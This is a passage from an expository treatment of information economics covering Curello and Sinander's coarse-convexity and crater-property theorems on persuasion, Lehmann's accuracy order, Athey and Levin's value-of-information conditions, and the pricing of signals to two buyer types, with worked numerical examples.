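> **Curello and Sinander's Theorem 1.** The function v is coarsely more convex than u if and only if, for every prior, the sender's optimal signals under v are not strictly less informative than those under u.

For an added convex function, this follows from the short argument in the previous section. The general proof uses interval dominance, extended from numbers to signals. The main step is to show that if G is optimal under u and F is less informative than G, then G is also at least as good as F under v. Curello and Sinander do this in three stages:

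1. **F reveals nothing and G has two posterior means, x and y.** If u rose above the line between x and y at some point, the sender could do better by merging some of G's results there. So u lies on or below the line, and coarse convexity implies the same for v. G is therefore at least as good as no information under v.
2. **F reveals nothing and G is any signal.** One can write G as a random choice among signals that each have at most two posterior means and the same average as G. Each of these must be optimal among its own contractions, or the sender could improve on G. Stage 1 applies to each, and averaging gives the result for G.
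3. **F and G are any two signals, with F less informative.** The sender can reach G by first observing F and then spreading out each of its posterior means. By stage 2, each of these spreads is worth at least zero under v, and so is their average.

Each stage preserves the strict inequalities in the definition. So if a strictly less informative signal became optimal under v, it would also have been optimal under u, and the old signal would still be optimal under v.

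Conversely, if v is not coarsely more convex than u, then there is a prior with only two possible states at which the sender switches to strictly less information.

### When the seller reveals something different

Now suppose someone guarantees the seller at least 3, whatever buyers expect. Her earnings at expected qualities of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 become 3, 3, 3, 7 and 10. The guarantee adds max(0, 3 − 6m), which is convex.

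| The test reveals | Earnings before | Earnings with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Only whether quality is 2 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Only whether quality is 0 | 4.67 | 5.67 |
| Quality exactly | 4.33 | 5.33 |

Before the guarantee, the seller merges the two lower qualities, because buyers who expect 0.5 pay as much as those who expect 1. Once the worst quality earns 3 by itself, she no longer needs to merge it with the middle one, which she can merge with the best instead. Neither test is more informative than the other.

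The table leaves out many signals, including random ones, but a convex function p can show that none of them does better. Suppose p is never below u, equals u at every posterior mean that F produces, and is straight over each range of states that F merges. Then for any other signal H,

E_H[u] ≤ E_H[p] ≤ E_prior[p] = E_F[p] = E_F[u].

The second inequality holds because the expectation of any convex function is highest under full revelation. The equality after it holds because merging states does not change the expectation of a function that is linear across them. Before the guarantee, p(m) = max(2 + 2m, 6m − 2) meets these conditions for the test that reveals only whether quality is 2. With the guarantee, p(m) = max(3 + m, 6m − 2) meets them for the test that reveals only whether quality is 0.

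### The crater property

The line 2 + 2m touches the graph of the seller's original payoff at m = 0.5, and the line 6m − 2 touches it between 1.5 and 2. The lines cross at m = 1, at a height of 4, where the payoff is only 3. Curello and Sinander show that this pattern must be excluded.

Their *crater property* concerns stretches where a smooth payoff u is first concave, then convex, then concave again, forming two humps with a valley between them. It requires the tangent at any point on the first hump and the tangent at any point on the second to cross on or below the graph of u. The valley must be wide and shallow with steep walls, like a crater. In particular, no straight line may be tangent to both humps. An analyst can check each valley separately, even though a change in u over one range can affect what the sender reveals about states far outside it.

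> **Curello and Sinander's Theorem 2.** Let u be a smooth payoff made up of finitely many pieces, each convex or concave. Then u has the crater property if and only if, for every prior, every payoff v of this kind that is coarsely more convex than u leads to a more informative signal.

Several signals may be optimal, so "more informative" here compares sets of optimal signals, using the weaker order described in the first section. The seller's payoff has corners, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The problem remains even if the corners are rounded off slightly.

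The proof that the property is necessary generalises the seller's case. Suppose two tangents cross above the graph. Then for some prior, the best signal reveals only whether the state is above or below the crossing point. Now suppose the payoff is raised to the left of that point so that it becomes convex there, and is unchanged on the right. The sender now reveals the lowest states exactly but merges those just below the crossing point with all the states above it, although the old signal kept them apart.

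To see why the property is sufficient, suppose the prior is spread continuously over an interval. If u has the crater property, the best signal divides this interval into subintervals. Within each one, it either reveals the exact state or merges all the states into a *pool*. The new signal is more informative than the old one if each of its pools lies inside an old pool.

Suppose instead that a new pool, with mean y′, extends further left than the old pool that contains y′, and that y′ is no higher than the old pool's mean. The crater property then restricts the shape of u near the left end of the old pool. The new pool therefore contains two points, one on each side of y′, such that u lies strictly below the line joining its values there. By coarse convexity, v(y′) must lie strictly below the line joining v's values at the same two points. But merging the new pool is optimal under v only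 if some straight line touches v at y′ and is nowhere below v across the pool. No such line exists, because it would be below v at one of the two points. The remaining cases are similar.

### S-shaped payoffs

A payoff is S-shaped if it is convex up to some point and concave beyond it. An S-shaped payoff has no valley between two humps, so it always has the crater property. The same is true of a payoff that is concave and then convex, and of a W-shaped payoff, which is convex, then concave, then convex. The seller's original payoff is M-shaped, the simplest shape that can violate the property.

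In *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) show that *upper censorship* is optimal under every prior exactly when the payoff is S-shaped. Upper censorship reveals every state below a cutoff and merges all the states above it. In *On Monotone Persuasion*, Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2025) point out that the best signal may need to randomise when there are finitely many states.

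To see how the cutoff moves, suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the payoff is

u(m) = km² − (2/3)m³,

with k between 2/3 and 2. If the cutoff is a, the merged states have mean b = (1 + a)/2. At the best cutoff, the tangent to u at b passes through the graph at a:

[u(b) − u(a)]/(b − a) = u′(b).

Solving this gives a = 3k/4 − 1/2. When k = 1, the sender reveals states below 1/4 and pools the rest at a posterior mean of 5/8. Raising k to 4/3 adds the convex function m²/3 to her payoff and moves the cutoff to 1/2. The pool shrinks from the top three quarters of the range to the top half, so the new signal is more informative.

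Earlier work showed that a sender with an S-shaped payoff reveals less when she becomes more risk-averse. Curello and Sinander find that only the less convex of the two payoffs has to meet a shape condition, and that this condition can be weakened from the S shape to the crater property.

The conclusion concerns the posterior mean, and it can fail under Blackwell's order. Suppose the sender's payoff is −m², so that she wants the posterior mean never to move from 1/2. She can achieve this by revealing whether the state is between 1/4 and 3/4, since the mean is 1/2 in either case. If her payoff changes to the one with k = 1, she reveals states below 1/4 and leaves a posterior mean of 5/8 otherwise. No signal can do this and also reveal whether the state is between 1/4 and 3/4, because it would have to separate the states above 3/4, whose mean is higher than 5/8. Theorem 1, however, holds under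 Blackwell's order.

### Two-point priors and changes in the other direction

If the prior has only two possible states, a coarsely more convex payoff always leads to a more informative signal, whatever the shape of u. Let x and w be the old signal's posterior means, choosing the most informative signal if there is a tie. Because the signal is optimal, u lies on or below the line joining its values at x and w. Because v is coarsely more convex, the same is true of v. The sender therefore never does strictly better with a posterior mean between x and w than by splitting it further, so her new posterior means can be at least as far apart as x and w. This extends the two-state results of Yoder and Whitmeyer beyond added convex functions. For every prior with more than two states, Curello and Sinander construct an M-shaped payoff and a coarsely more convex S-shaped one for which the conclusion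 fails.

Reversing a change in payoffs reverses its effect, but requiring the crater property of the starting payoff does not ensure that a coarsely less convex payoff leads to less information. With the guarantee, the seller's payoff is S-shaped. Removing the guarantee makes it coarsely less convex, but because the new payoff is M-shaped, she switches from revealing only whether quality is 0 to revealing only whether it is 2, which is not less informative. For every coarsely less convex payoff to lead to less information, whatever the prior, the starting payoff must be concave or convex throughout.

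Curello and Sinander use this result to show how demanding the classical conditions are here. Quah and Strulovici's theorem for partially ordered choices needs only one of the two payoffs to satisfy the supermodularity-type condition. But if the starting payoff satisfied it for every prior, every coarsely less convex payoff would lead to less information, so the starting payoff would have to be concave or convex throughout.

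### Better-informed senders and payoffs with several averages

The sender may also become better informed. Suppose the seller has the guarantee but at first knows only whether her product's quality is 2. She reveals what she knows and earns 5.33. If she then learns the exact quality, she can earn 5.67 by revealing only whether it is 0. A buyer who wants to know whether the quality is 2 now learns less, even though the seller knows more. Curello and Sinander prove that no change of prior leads to more information for every payoff u, at least when both priors spread probability continuously over the whole range.

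The problem is much simpler if the sender must release a given signal and can only add to it. She can then spread beliefs from each posterior mean as far as the ends of the range, much as she can with a two-point prior. Any coarsely more convex payoff makes her reveal more, and so does a more informative given signal.

Theorem 1 still holds if the payoff depends on several averages, such as a product's expected quality and its expected durability. Theorem 2 does not, because a payoff can then be convex in one direction and concave in another. Let the state be a point (s₁, s₂), equally likely to be anywhere in a disc around zero, and let the payoff be m₁² − m₂², where m₁ and m₂ are the posterior means of the coordinates. The sender wants m₁ to vary and m₂ to stay put, so she reveals s₁ and nothing else. Now add the convex function (m₁ + m₂)². The payoff becomes 2m₁² + 2m₁m₂. Written in terms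 of axes tilted by 22.5 degrees, this is

(√2 + 1)n₁² − (√2 − 1)n₂²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the posterior means along the new axes. She therefore reveals the state's position along the first tilted axis and no longer reveals s₁. The two signals cannot be ranked. Curello and Sinander show that an example like this exists for every smooth payoff of several averages that is neither concave nor convex.

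### Why costly learning rarely qualifies

For someone who pays for her own information, u = V − c, where the value function V and the cost c are both convex. A change that adds a convex function to V still rules out strictly less learning. But the difference between two convex functions can approximate any continuous function, so the convexity of V and c does not guarantee the crater property, which depends on how sharply they curve relative to each other.

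Even the simplest problem can fail the test. Suppose the state is a number s between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker can take an action that pays s or one that pays 1 − s. With the previous section's cost function, 2(m − 1/2)², her net payoff at a distance d from one half is the same as in the guessing problem:

1/2 + d − 2d².

This payoff has two humps, at 1/4 and 3/4, with a sharp valley between them. The tangents at points a distance d on either side of one half cross at one half, at a height of 1/2 + 2d², while the payoff there is only 1/2. Slightly rounding the bottom of the valley does not fix this. If the prior has two states, raising the stakes still makes the decision maker learn more. With more states, there is some higher-stakes problem and some prior for which she learns something different rather than more.

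A cost proportional to the distance between m and the prior mean gives a W-shaped payoff. The cost is linear on either side of the prior mean, so subtracting it from V leaves the payoff convex on each side. Curello and Sinander doubt that more general conditions will be easy to interpret.

### Quality ratings

The crater property is easier to satisfy when u comes from other people's behaviour. Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Optimal quality certification*, studies a regulator who decides how finely a rating reports a product's quality in order to maximise the consumer's surplus. A producer, who alone knows its efficiency t, chooses a price and a quality x at a cost of c(x)/t. A consumer sees the price and the rating, but not the quality, and decides whether to buy. The producer chooses quality after seeing the rating rule, so the rule affects the quality produced as well as what the consumer learns.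 Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, studies a similar problem for a school, whose grading policy affects both how hard students work and what employers know about them.

Under Zapechelnyuk's assumptions about the consumer's alternatives and the shape of costs, the regulator's problem is equivalent to that of a sender with payoff

u(m) = −G(m),

where G is the distribution function of the producer's efficiency. The prior in this equivalent problem does not depend on G. A more informative rating corresponds to one under which every type of producer is at least as well off.

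Suppose quality becomes harder to produce, in the sense that the ratio of the new density of efficiency t to the old one falls as t rises. Low efficiencies are then relatively more likely, and the new distribution function is a concave transformation of the old one, so the new −G is an increasing convex transformation of the old −G. If the density of t rises to a single peak and then falls, G is S-shaped and −G is concave and then convex. This shape gives −G the crater property, so Curello and Sinander conclude that ratings should become more informative when quality becomes harder to produce.

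### Delegated discretion

In a delegation problem, a principal lets a better-informed agent decide but limits the decisions he may take, as in Szalay's model. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) show in *Persuasion Meets Delegation* that choosing which decisions to allow is equivalent to choosing what information to reveal.

The proof uses a third problem. An agent can act or not, and acting is better for him when the state is higher. The principal offers a menu of tests, each of which reveals whether the state is above a particular cutoff. The agent picks one test and acts if the state passes it. He is in effect choosing a cutoff, so the menu is a set of permitted decisions. The cutoffs on the menu also divide the states into intervals, and the agent would behave the same way if he learned which interval contains the state. Removing a cutoff from the menu therefore both bans a decision and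 merges two intervals.

The same payoffs can lead to different behaviour in the two problems, even though the problems are equivalent. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the agent wants his decision to match it. If he learns only whether the state is above 1/3, he chooses 1/6 or 2/3. If he knows the state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, he switches between them at 5/12. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk therefore swap the roles of decisions and states when they translate one problem into the other.

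Curello and Sinander use a related equivalence to ask when a principal should give an agent more discretion. An agent of type x gets ax − c(a) from action a, and the principal gets a·b(x) − c(a), so she wants him to act as if his type were b(x). If he always wants a lower action than she does, by the same margin β in his type, then b(x) = x + β. Let G be the distribution function of his type. The equivalent sender's payoff is

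u(x) = ∫₀ˣ [x − b(y)] dG(y) = ∫₀ˣ G(y) dy − βG(x).

In the sender's problem, the cost c affects only the prior, and a more informative signal corresponds to a rule that leaves every type of agent at least as well off.

Now let the disagreement shrink from β to β′, and write λ = β′/β. The new payoff is

λu(x) + (1 − λ)∫₀ˣ G(y) dy.

The integral is convex because its slope, G, never falls. The new payoff is therefore coarsely more convex than the old one, by the test given earlier with Φ(k, x) = λk + (1 − λ)∫₀ˣ G(y) dy. The difference between the two payoffs, (β − β′)G(x), need not be convex, because G usually isn't.

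It follows that the principal never gives the agent strictly less discretion when their interests move closer together in this way. To show that she gives him more, one also needs the crater property. If g is the density of his type, then

u″(x) = g(x) − βg′(x) = g(x)[1 − β(log g)′(x)].

When log g is concave, as it is for many single-peaked densities, the term in square brackets never falls as x rises. The payoff u is then concave at first and convex afterwards, so it has the crater property. Curello and Sinander also assume that the density falls to zero at both ends of its range and that the disagreement is not too large on average.

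According to the ally principle, a principal gives more freedom to an agent whose aims are closer to hers. Bengt Holmström proved a version of it in 1984 for principals who can only set upper and lower limits on a decision. The principle can fail when the principal can permit any set of decisions, because she may respond to closer aims by allowing some new decisions and banning some old ones. The conditions above rule out that response without restricting her to upper and lower limits.

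## Problems in which higher states call for higher actions

Curello and Sinander could rank more signals than Blackwell because they considered only people for whom nothing but the posterior mean matters. Another restriction is suitable when the whole posterior matters but the states and actions both have a natural order. For example, a firm wants a larger plant when demand is higher, and an investor wants to put more into a project when its return is higher.

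Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, proposed comparing signals only in problems of this kind, because it is too strong to require one signal to do better in every decision problem, as Blackwell's order does. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2022) make the same point about prediction algorithms, few of which Blackwell's order can rank.

Suppose the depth of the rock in the surveyor's problem is a whole number of metres from 1 to 10, all equally likely. A fine probe gives a reading within 1 metre of the true depth and a coarse probe within 1.5 metres, with all errors in the range equally likely. The fine probe is not more informative in Blackwell's sense, although it looks better. Its reading usually leaves two neighbouring depths equally likely, one odd and one even. The coarse probe usually leaves three, and the outer two are both odd or both even. Someone who has to guess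 whether the depth is odd or even is therefore right 67% of the time with the coarse probe and only 55% with the fine one, though few people who care about depth face a decision like that.

### Why a higher reading leads to a higher action

Write f(x|ω) for the probability, or probability density, of reading x in state ω. A signal has *monotone likelihood ratios* if, for any readings x′ > x and states ω′ > ω,

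f(x′|ω′) f(x|ω) ≥ f(x′|ω) f(x|ω′).

If none of these terms is zero, this means the ratio f(x|ω′)/f(x|ω) does not fall as x rises. By Bayes's rule, the posterior odds of ω′ against ω are this ratio times the prior odds, so a higher reading never lowers the odds of a higher state against a lower one, whatever the prior. Both probes have this property, but a test that reveals only whether the depth is 5 lacks it, whichever way its two results are ordered.

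Athey (1998), in *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, a working paper published in 2002, gives conditions on payoffs and signals that together make the best action rise:

> **Athey's theorem.** If the payoff satisfies single crossing in the action and the state, and the signal has monotone likelihood ratios, then the set of best actions rises with the signal's reading in the strong set order.

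To see why, let r(ω) be the gain from taking a higher action instead of a lower one. By single crossing, there is a state ω₀ such that r is never positive below it and never negative from it upwards. (If r never changes sign, the result is immediate.) Let p and p′ be the posteriors after readings x and x′ > x, and suppose both give every state a positive probability. Their ratio R(ω) = p′(ω)/p(ω) does not fall as ω rises. The expected gain after the higher reading is

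Σ r(ω) p′(ω) = Σ r(ω) [R(ω) − R(ω₀)] p(ω) + R(ω₀) Σ r(ω) p(ω).

In the first sum on the right, r(ω) and the bracket are both non-positive below ω₀ and both non-negative above it, so no term is negative. If the higher action was worth taking after x, the last sum is also non-negative, so the higher action is still worth taking after x′. The expected payoff therefore has single crossing in the action and the reading, and the Monotonicity Theorem applies.

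Neither condition can be weakened alone. Suppose R is lower in the higher of two states. Let the gain be −1 in the lower state, just enough in the higher state to make the decision-maker indifferent after x, and negligible elsewhere. She then strictly prefers the lower action after the higher reading. In *Risk and Monotone Comparative Statics Without Independence*, Raymond and Song (2026) extend Athey's results beyond expected utility to other models of choice under risk, and find that the results then typically require stronger conditions on the utility function.

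An outsider who sees neither the payoffs nor the signal can still test the two conditions together if they know how often people choose each action in each state. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, shows that some single-crossing payoff and some signal with monotone likelihood ratios can explain these frequencies if and only if the frequencies themselves have monotone likelihood ratios. For example, if firms build three large plants for every small one when demand is middling, they must build at least three large plants for every small one when demand is high. A failed test doesn't show which of the two conditions is violated.

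Monotone likelihood ratios allow the expected gain to stay at zero over a range of readings. With the fine probe, any reading between 5 and 6 gives the same posterior, so someone who is indifferent at 5.1 is still indifferent at 5.9. Orrillo (2026), in *Strictly Speaking*, proves that strictly increasing likelihood ratios are exactly the condition that rules this out. Under that condition, once the expected gain reaches zero, it is strictly positive at every higher reading.

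But even strictly increasing ratios do not guarantee that the expected gain has a positive slope where it crosses zero. In Orrillo's example, the weights are e^(ωx³) on states between 0 and 2, and the gain is −1 for states up to 1 and +1 above. Near x = 0, the weighted gain is approximately x³, which changes sign with a slope of zero. The decision-maker still switches once, from the lower action to the higher, but the implicit function theorem can't be applied at the switch. For that, the derivative of log f with respect to x must strictly increase with the state. Orrillo finds that a well-known 2005 paper on auctions in which bidders offer shares of future profits or other securities relied on a positive slope without this condition. The paper's revenue ranking still holds, although the new proof for first-price auctions needs an extra regularity condition.

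### Lehmann's order

Let X and Y be two signals with monotone likelihood ratios. For a reading x of signal X in state ω, let T(x, ω) be the reading of Y that has the same rank in that state. In other words, Y falls at or below T(x, ω) with the same probability as X falls at or below x. Then Y is *more accurate* than X if

T(x, ω) does not fall as ω rises, for every x.

For the two probes, a coarse error of 1.5 metres has the same rank as a fine error of 1 metre, so T(x, ω) = (2x + ω)/3. A coarse reading of 5 corresponds to a fine reading of 4.67 if the true depth is 4, and of 5.33 if it is 6. The fine probe is more accurate because the corresponding fine reading rises with the true depth.

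To see why this makes Y better, suppose the decision-maker chooses between acting and not acting, and acting is better than not acting in state ω₀ and above. With X, she acts when the reading is above some cutoff c. With Y, suppose she acts when the reading is above T(c, ω₀). In state ω₀ she then acts equally often with either signal. In any other state ω, the probability that she acts with X equals the probability that Y's reading is above T(c, ω). In higher states, T(c, ω) is at least T(c, ω₀), so she acts at least as often with Y as with X. In lower states, T(c, ω) is at most T(c, ω₀), so she acts no more often with Y. Her expected payoff with Y is therefore at least as high in every state, so she prefers Y whatever her prior.

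For example, suppose acting is worthwhile at depths of 6 metres or more and the cutoff for the coarse probe is 5.5. The cutoff for the fine probe is then 5.67. At a depth of 6, she acts two thirds of the time with either probe. At a depth of 5, where acting is a mistake, she acts a third of the time with the coarse probe and a sixth of the time with the fine one.

With more actions, she can set a separate cutoff for each step up in the same way. The cutoffs stay in order if higher steps become worthwhile at higher states. This condition holds in the problems Lehmann studied, where each state has an ideal action, the ideal action rises with the state, and payoffs fall as the action moves away from the ideal.

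Persico (1996), who introduced the term accuracy, found in *Information Acquisition in Affiliated Decision Problems* that for single-crossing payoffs and signals of this kind the order is necessary as well as sufficient, and that Blackwell's order is a special case of it. Accuracy ranks more pairs of signals than Blackwell's order only when there are three or more states. *The Value of Information in Monotone Decision Problems* (Athey and Levin 2001), which circulated as a working paper in 1998 and appeared in a journal in 2018, cites a result by Jewitt that the two orders coincide when the prior has only two possible states. The fine probe is more informative for any two depths taken alone, but the odd-or-even problem needs more than two.

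### Wider and narrower classes of payoffs

*Complementary Information Sources* (2026) points out that Lehmann's formulation differs from the single-crossing one that economists later adopted. The earlier plant capacity example violates single crossing but meets Lehmann's conditions, since profit has one peak at each level of demand and the peak moves to a higher capacity as demand rises. A payoff with fixed costs can have several peaks, which violates Lehmann's conditions, and still satisfy single crossing.

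Quah and Strulovici cover both cases with the interval dominance order. If the payoff at each higher state dominates the payoff at each lower one in that order, and the decision-maker can choose any action in an interval, then higher readings still lead to higher actions and she still prefers the more accurate signal. They also show that someone with no prior can consider only rules under which the action rises with the reading, because for any other rule, some rule of this kind does at least as well in every state. According to *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024), economists have since applied Lehmann's order to auctions, finance, screening and grantmaking, and extended it to people averse to ambiguity.

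Athey and Levin instead assume more about payoffs and fix the prior, which lets them rank more signals. Suppose the payoff has increasing differences in the action and the state, meaning that the gain from a higher action never falls as the state rises. The analyst then doesn't need monotone likelihood ratios, only that a higher reading never lowers the probability that the state is above any given level (*first-order stochastic dominance*).

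Signal Y is then worth at least as much as X to everyone with that prior and such a payoff if and only if, for every fraction z, the average posterior over the highest fraction z of Y's readings dominates the same average for X. On average, high readings of Y are then stronger evidence of high states than high readings of X are, and low readings of Y are stronger evidence of low states.

Athey and Levin give an example with three states, two readings and these joint probabilities, in 24ths:

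| Signal and reading | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X low | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| X high | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Y low | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Y high | 2 | 4 | 6 |

After a high reading, state 3 has probability 1/2 under Y but only 5/12 under X, while state 1 has the same probability under both. Suppose acting yields gains of −2, 1 and 1.5 in states 1, 2 and 3. The decision-maker acts after a high reading and expects 9/24 with Y and 8.5/24 with X. If the gains are instead −2, 1.5 and 1, they still change sign only once but no longer increase with the state. She now expects 8/24 with Y and 8.5/24 with X, because Y is worse at separating state 1 from state 2.

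The ranking also depends on the prior. Athey and Levin prove that if Y must be better for every prior, the condition is again Lehmann's. In that case, assuming increasing differences instead of single crossing does not make any more signals comparable.

### When a payoff change makes accuracy worth more

Now let a change replace the payoff u with û, and let α(x) and α̂(x) be the best actions after reading x under the old and new payoffs. Athey and Levin define

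w(ω, x) = û(ω, α̂(x)) − u(ω, α(x)),

the change in what the decision-maker receives in state ω after reading x, once she has adjusted her action. Suppose the available signals form a smooth family indexed by a number θ, such as the precision of an instrument, and a higher θ gives a better signal in the order that suits the payoffs. Their condition for payoffs with increasing differences is this:

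> If w(ω, x′) − w(ω, x) does not fall as ω rises, for all x′ > x and at every θ, then each small increase in θ is worth at least as much under û as under u.

For payoffs with single crossing, the difference w(ω, x′) − w(ω, x) need only have single crossing in ω.

The proof relies on the envelope theorem. When the signal improves slightly, the decision-maker adjusts how she responds to it, but this has no first-order effect on her payoff because her response was already optimal. One can therefore hold α and α̂ fixed and consider only how the improvement changes the joint distribution of readings and states. It makes high readings more likely in high states and low readings more likely in low ones, and the condition ensures that this raises the expectation of w. The change in payoffs thus makes information more valuable because it makes a better match between action and state worth more.

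Adding up the small increases extends this conclusion to any two signals in the family. The payoff from θ, net of any cost C(θ), therefore has increasing differences in θ and the change in payoffs. Since θ is a single number, the change raises the decision-maker's optimal choices of θ in the strong set order.

This approach began with Persico's *Information Acquisition in Auctions* (2000), which studied single-crossing payoffs. Persico calls one decision problem more *risk-sensitive* than another when a condition of this kind holds, and shows that information is worth more in the more risk-sensitive problem. He applies this to auctions, where bidders acquire more information under a first-price format than a second-price one. The winner of a first-price auction pays her own bid, so overbidding costs her money even when a lower bid would also have won, whereas the winner of a second-price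 auction pays the highest losing bid.

A change can also make information more valuable by moving the action to a level where the state matters more. Athey and Levin consider a firm that hires labour without knowing how productive the labour will be. If the state's effect on the marginal product of labour grows as the firm hires more, then under some regularity conditions a wage subsidy leads the firm to hire more and to gather more information. A wage tax has the opposite effect.

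### Quadratic loss, where the two tests agree

Return to the surveyor, who loses k times the square of her error. Her best estimate after reading x is the posterior mean m(x), whatever k is. When k rises to k̂,

w(ω, x′) − w(ω, x) = (k̂ − k) [m(x′) − m(x)] [2ω − m(x′) − m(x)].

This rises with ω, because a higher reading raises the posterior mean. The change therefore passes Athey and Levin's test, as it passed the convexity test earlier. Athey and Levin also list simpler sufficient conditions that use only derivatives of the payoff. Those conditions don't cover this case, because one of them rules out changes that make the payoff more concave in the action.

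The agreement extends to any payoff of the form aω − c(a). The best action then depends only on the posterior mean m, and the test requires that α̂(m) − α(m) not fall as m rises. By the envelope theorem, the slope of each value function at m is the best action at m, so α̂(m) − α(m) is the slope of V̂ − V. The test is therefore met exactly when V̂ − V is convex over the range of posterior means that the signals can produce.

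Athey and Levin's comparison of a monopolist with a planner who maximises total surplus has this form when demand is linear and marginal cost doesn't vary with output. Suppose the price is 10 − q when output is q, and marginal cost is 2 or 6 with equal probability. If expected marginal cost is c, the monopolist produces (10 − c)/2 and earns (10 − c)²/4. The planner produces 10 − c and obtains a surplus of (10 − c)²/2. Learning the cost is worth 1 to the monopolist and 2 to the planner, whose output responds twice as strongly to news about costs. Only the planner would commission a cost study priced at 1.5. Athey and Levin reach the same conclusion for other demand and cost curves, under conditions on their curvature.

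### Where the two tests differ

The convexity test applies to any payoffs, while Athey and Levin's condition requires that both the old and the new payoffs favour higher actions in higher states. But their condition also covers pairs of signals that Blackwell's order can't rank. With k = 1, the surveyor's expected loss is 0.57 with the coarse probe and 0.23 with the fine one, so the fine probe is worth 0.34 more. Doubling k doubles this difference to 0.68. The convexity test alone could not have established that the difference would grow, because the fine probe is not more informative than the coarse one in Blackwell's order.

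A convex addition can lower the value of such a step. Suppose the surveyor, with k = 1, also wins a prize of 4 if she correctly guesses whether the depth is odd or even. This adds a second decision, so every step to a more informative signal is worth at least as much as before. But switching from the coarse probe to the fine one lowers her chance of winning the prize from 67% to 55%, so the fine probe goes from being worth 0.34 more than the coarse probe to being worth about 0.12 less.

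A change can also fail the convexity test but pass Athey and Levin's. Suppose demand is equally likely to be low, middling or high. A firm builds capacity a at a cost of a²/2, and each unit of capacity earns 0 when demand is low, 2 when it is middling and 3 when it is high. A new customer who buys only when demand is high raises earnings per unit at high demand from 3 to 4. The firm's best capacity equals the expected earnings per unit, so its value function is half the square of that expectation.

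| The firm learns | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether demand is middling | 0.03 | 0 |
| Only whether demand is high | 0.44 | 1 |
| Demand exactly | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Learning whether demand is middling loses its value because the firm now expects to earn 2 per unit either way. The change in the value function is therefore not convex. But a signal with only these two results falls outside Athey and Levin's framework, since neither posterior dominates the other. Their condition holds for signals whose higher readings point to higher demand. A higher reading now raises capacity by at least as much as before, and each unit's earnings rise with demand by at least as much as before, so a good match between capacity and demand is worth more.

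Athey and Levin's condition requires more knowledge of the signal than the convexity test does. The readings must have an order, each signal in the family must rank above the last, and the best response to each reading generally depends on the prior and the signal. In the capacity example, the sign of the effect is clear without calculating those responses. In other cases, an analyst who knows only the payoffs can apply the convexity test but not their condition.

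## Two uses of the inequality: pricing signals and testing choice data

So far, the analyst has predicted which signal one person will choose when her payoffs change. The same reasoning applies to two people buying from one seller, and to a researcher who sees people's decisions but not the cost of their evidence.

Suppose two buyers share a prior but have different value functions, V₁ and V₂. From a menu of priced signals, buyer 1 picks F₁ at price P₁ and buyer 2 picks F₂ at price P₂. Write E₁ and E₂ for expectations over the posteriors of F₁ and F₂. Neither buyer would rather have the other's purchase, so

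E₁[V₁] − P₁ ≥ E₂[V₁] − P₂,

E₂[V₂] − P₂ ≥ E₁[V₂] − P₁.

Adding the two lines cancels the prices and leaves

E₁[V₁ − V₂] ≥ E₂[V₁ − V₂].

This holds whatever the shape of V₁ − V₂. If V₁ − V₂ is convex, buyer 2 can buy a strictly more informative signal than buyer 1 only if both buyers are indifferent between the two purchases.

There is also a converse. A price gap P₁ − P₂ steers each buyer to the intended signal if it lies between the extra value of F₁ over F₂ to buyer 2 and its extra value to buyer 1:

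E₁[V₂] − E₂[V₂] ≤ P₁ − P₂ ≤ E₁[V₁] − E₂[V₁].

Such a gap exists exactly when the inequality above holds.

### Selling to two kinds of buyer

Whitmeyer applies this to a monopolist who can produce any signal, at a cost from the standard family, but cannot tell which of two types a buyer is. The two types' value functions differ by a convex function.

Suppose that in the guessing problem with its even prior, a quarter of the buyers are high-stakes and win 2 for a correct guess, while the rest are low-stakes and win 1. Let x be a signal's accuracy minus one half, so a perfect signal has x = 1/2. The signal is worth 2x to a high-stakes buyer and x to a low-stakes buyer. It costs the seller 2x², the quadratic cost used earlier.

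If the seller could tell the two kinds of buyer apart, she would choose x to maximise 2x − 2x² for the first kind and x − 2x² for the second. She would sell the first kind x = 1/2 at a price of 1 and the second kind x = 1/4 at a price of 1/4, charging each buyer the full value. These qualities are efficient because they maximise the buyer's value minus the cost of production.

These prices fail when the seller cannot tell the buyers apart. A high-stakes buyer gains 1/4 from the weaker signal, which is worth 1/2 to him and priced at 1/4, but gains nothing from the perfect signal at a price of 1. To sell him the perfect signal, she has to cut its price to 3/4, so that he gains 1/4 from it too.

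She can do better by making the weaker signal worse. If she sells quality x₂ at price x₂, a high-stakes buyer could take it and keep 2x₂ − x₂ = x₂. The most she can charge him for quality x₁ is therefore 2x₁ − x₂, and her average profit per buyer is

¼(2x₁ − x₂ − 2x₁²) + ¾(x₂ − 2x₂²).

The best x₁ is still 1/2. Setting the derivative with respect to x₂ to zero gives 1 − 4x₂ = 1/3, so x₂ = 1/6.

| Seller's offer | High-stakes buyer | Low-stakes buyer | Average profit |
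|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient signals, buyers recognised | Accuracy 100% for 1 | Accuracy 75% for 1/4 | 0.219 |
| Efficient signals, buyers not recognised | Accuracy 100% for 3/4 | Accuracy 75% for 1/4 | 0.156 |
| Best menu, buyers not recognised | Accuracy 100% for 5/6 | Accuracy 67% for 1/6 | 0.167 |
| Perfect signal only, for 1 | Accuracy 100% for 1 | Nothing | 0.125 |

Lowering the weaker signal's accuracy from 75% to 67% reduces the profit on each low-stakes buyer from 1/8 to 1/9 but lets the seller raise the price of the perfect signal from 3/4 to 5/6. If at least half of the buyers had high stakes, she would stop selling to low-stakes buyers.

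If signals cost nothing to produce, profit would rise with x₂ up to 1/2, and the seller would offer everyone the perfect signal at a price of 1/2. This result can change when buyers differ in other ways. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) studies a symmetric setting with many types of buyer and a uniform prior. Selling only full information is optimal in that setting if higher types' payoffs are increasingly concave in beliefs. If they are strictly increasingly convex, the best menu consists of "truth-or-noise" signals, which reveal the state with some probability and otherwise produce noise.

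### The general argument, and three or more states

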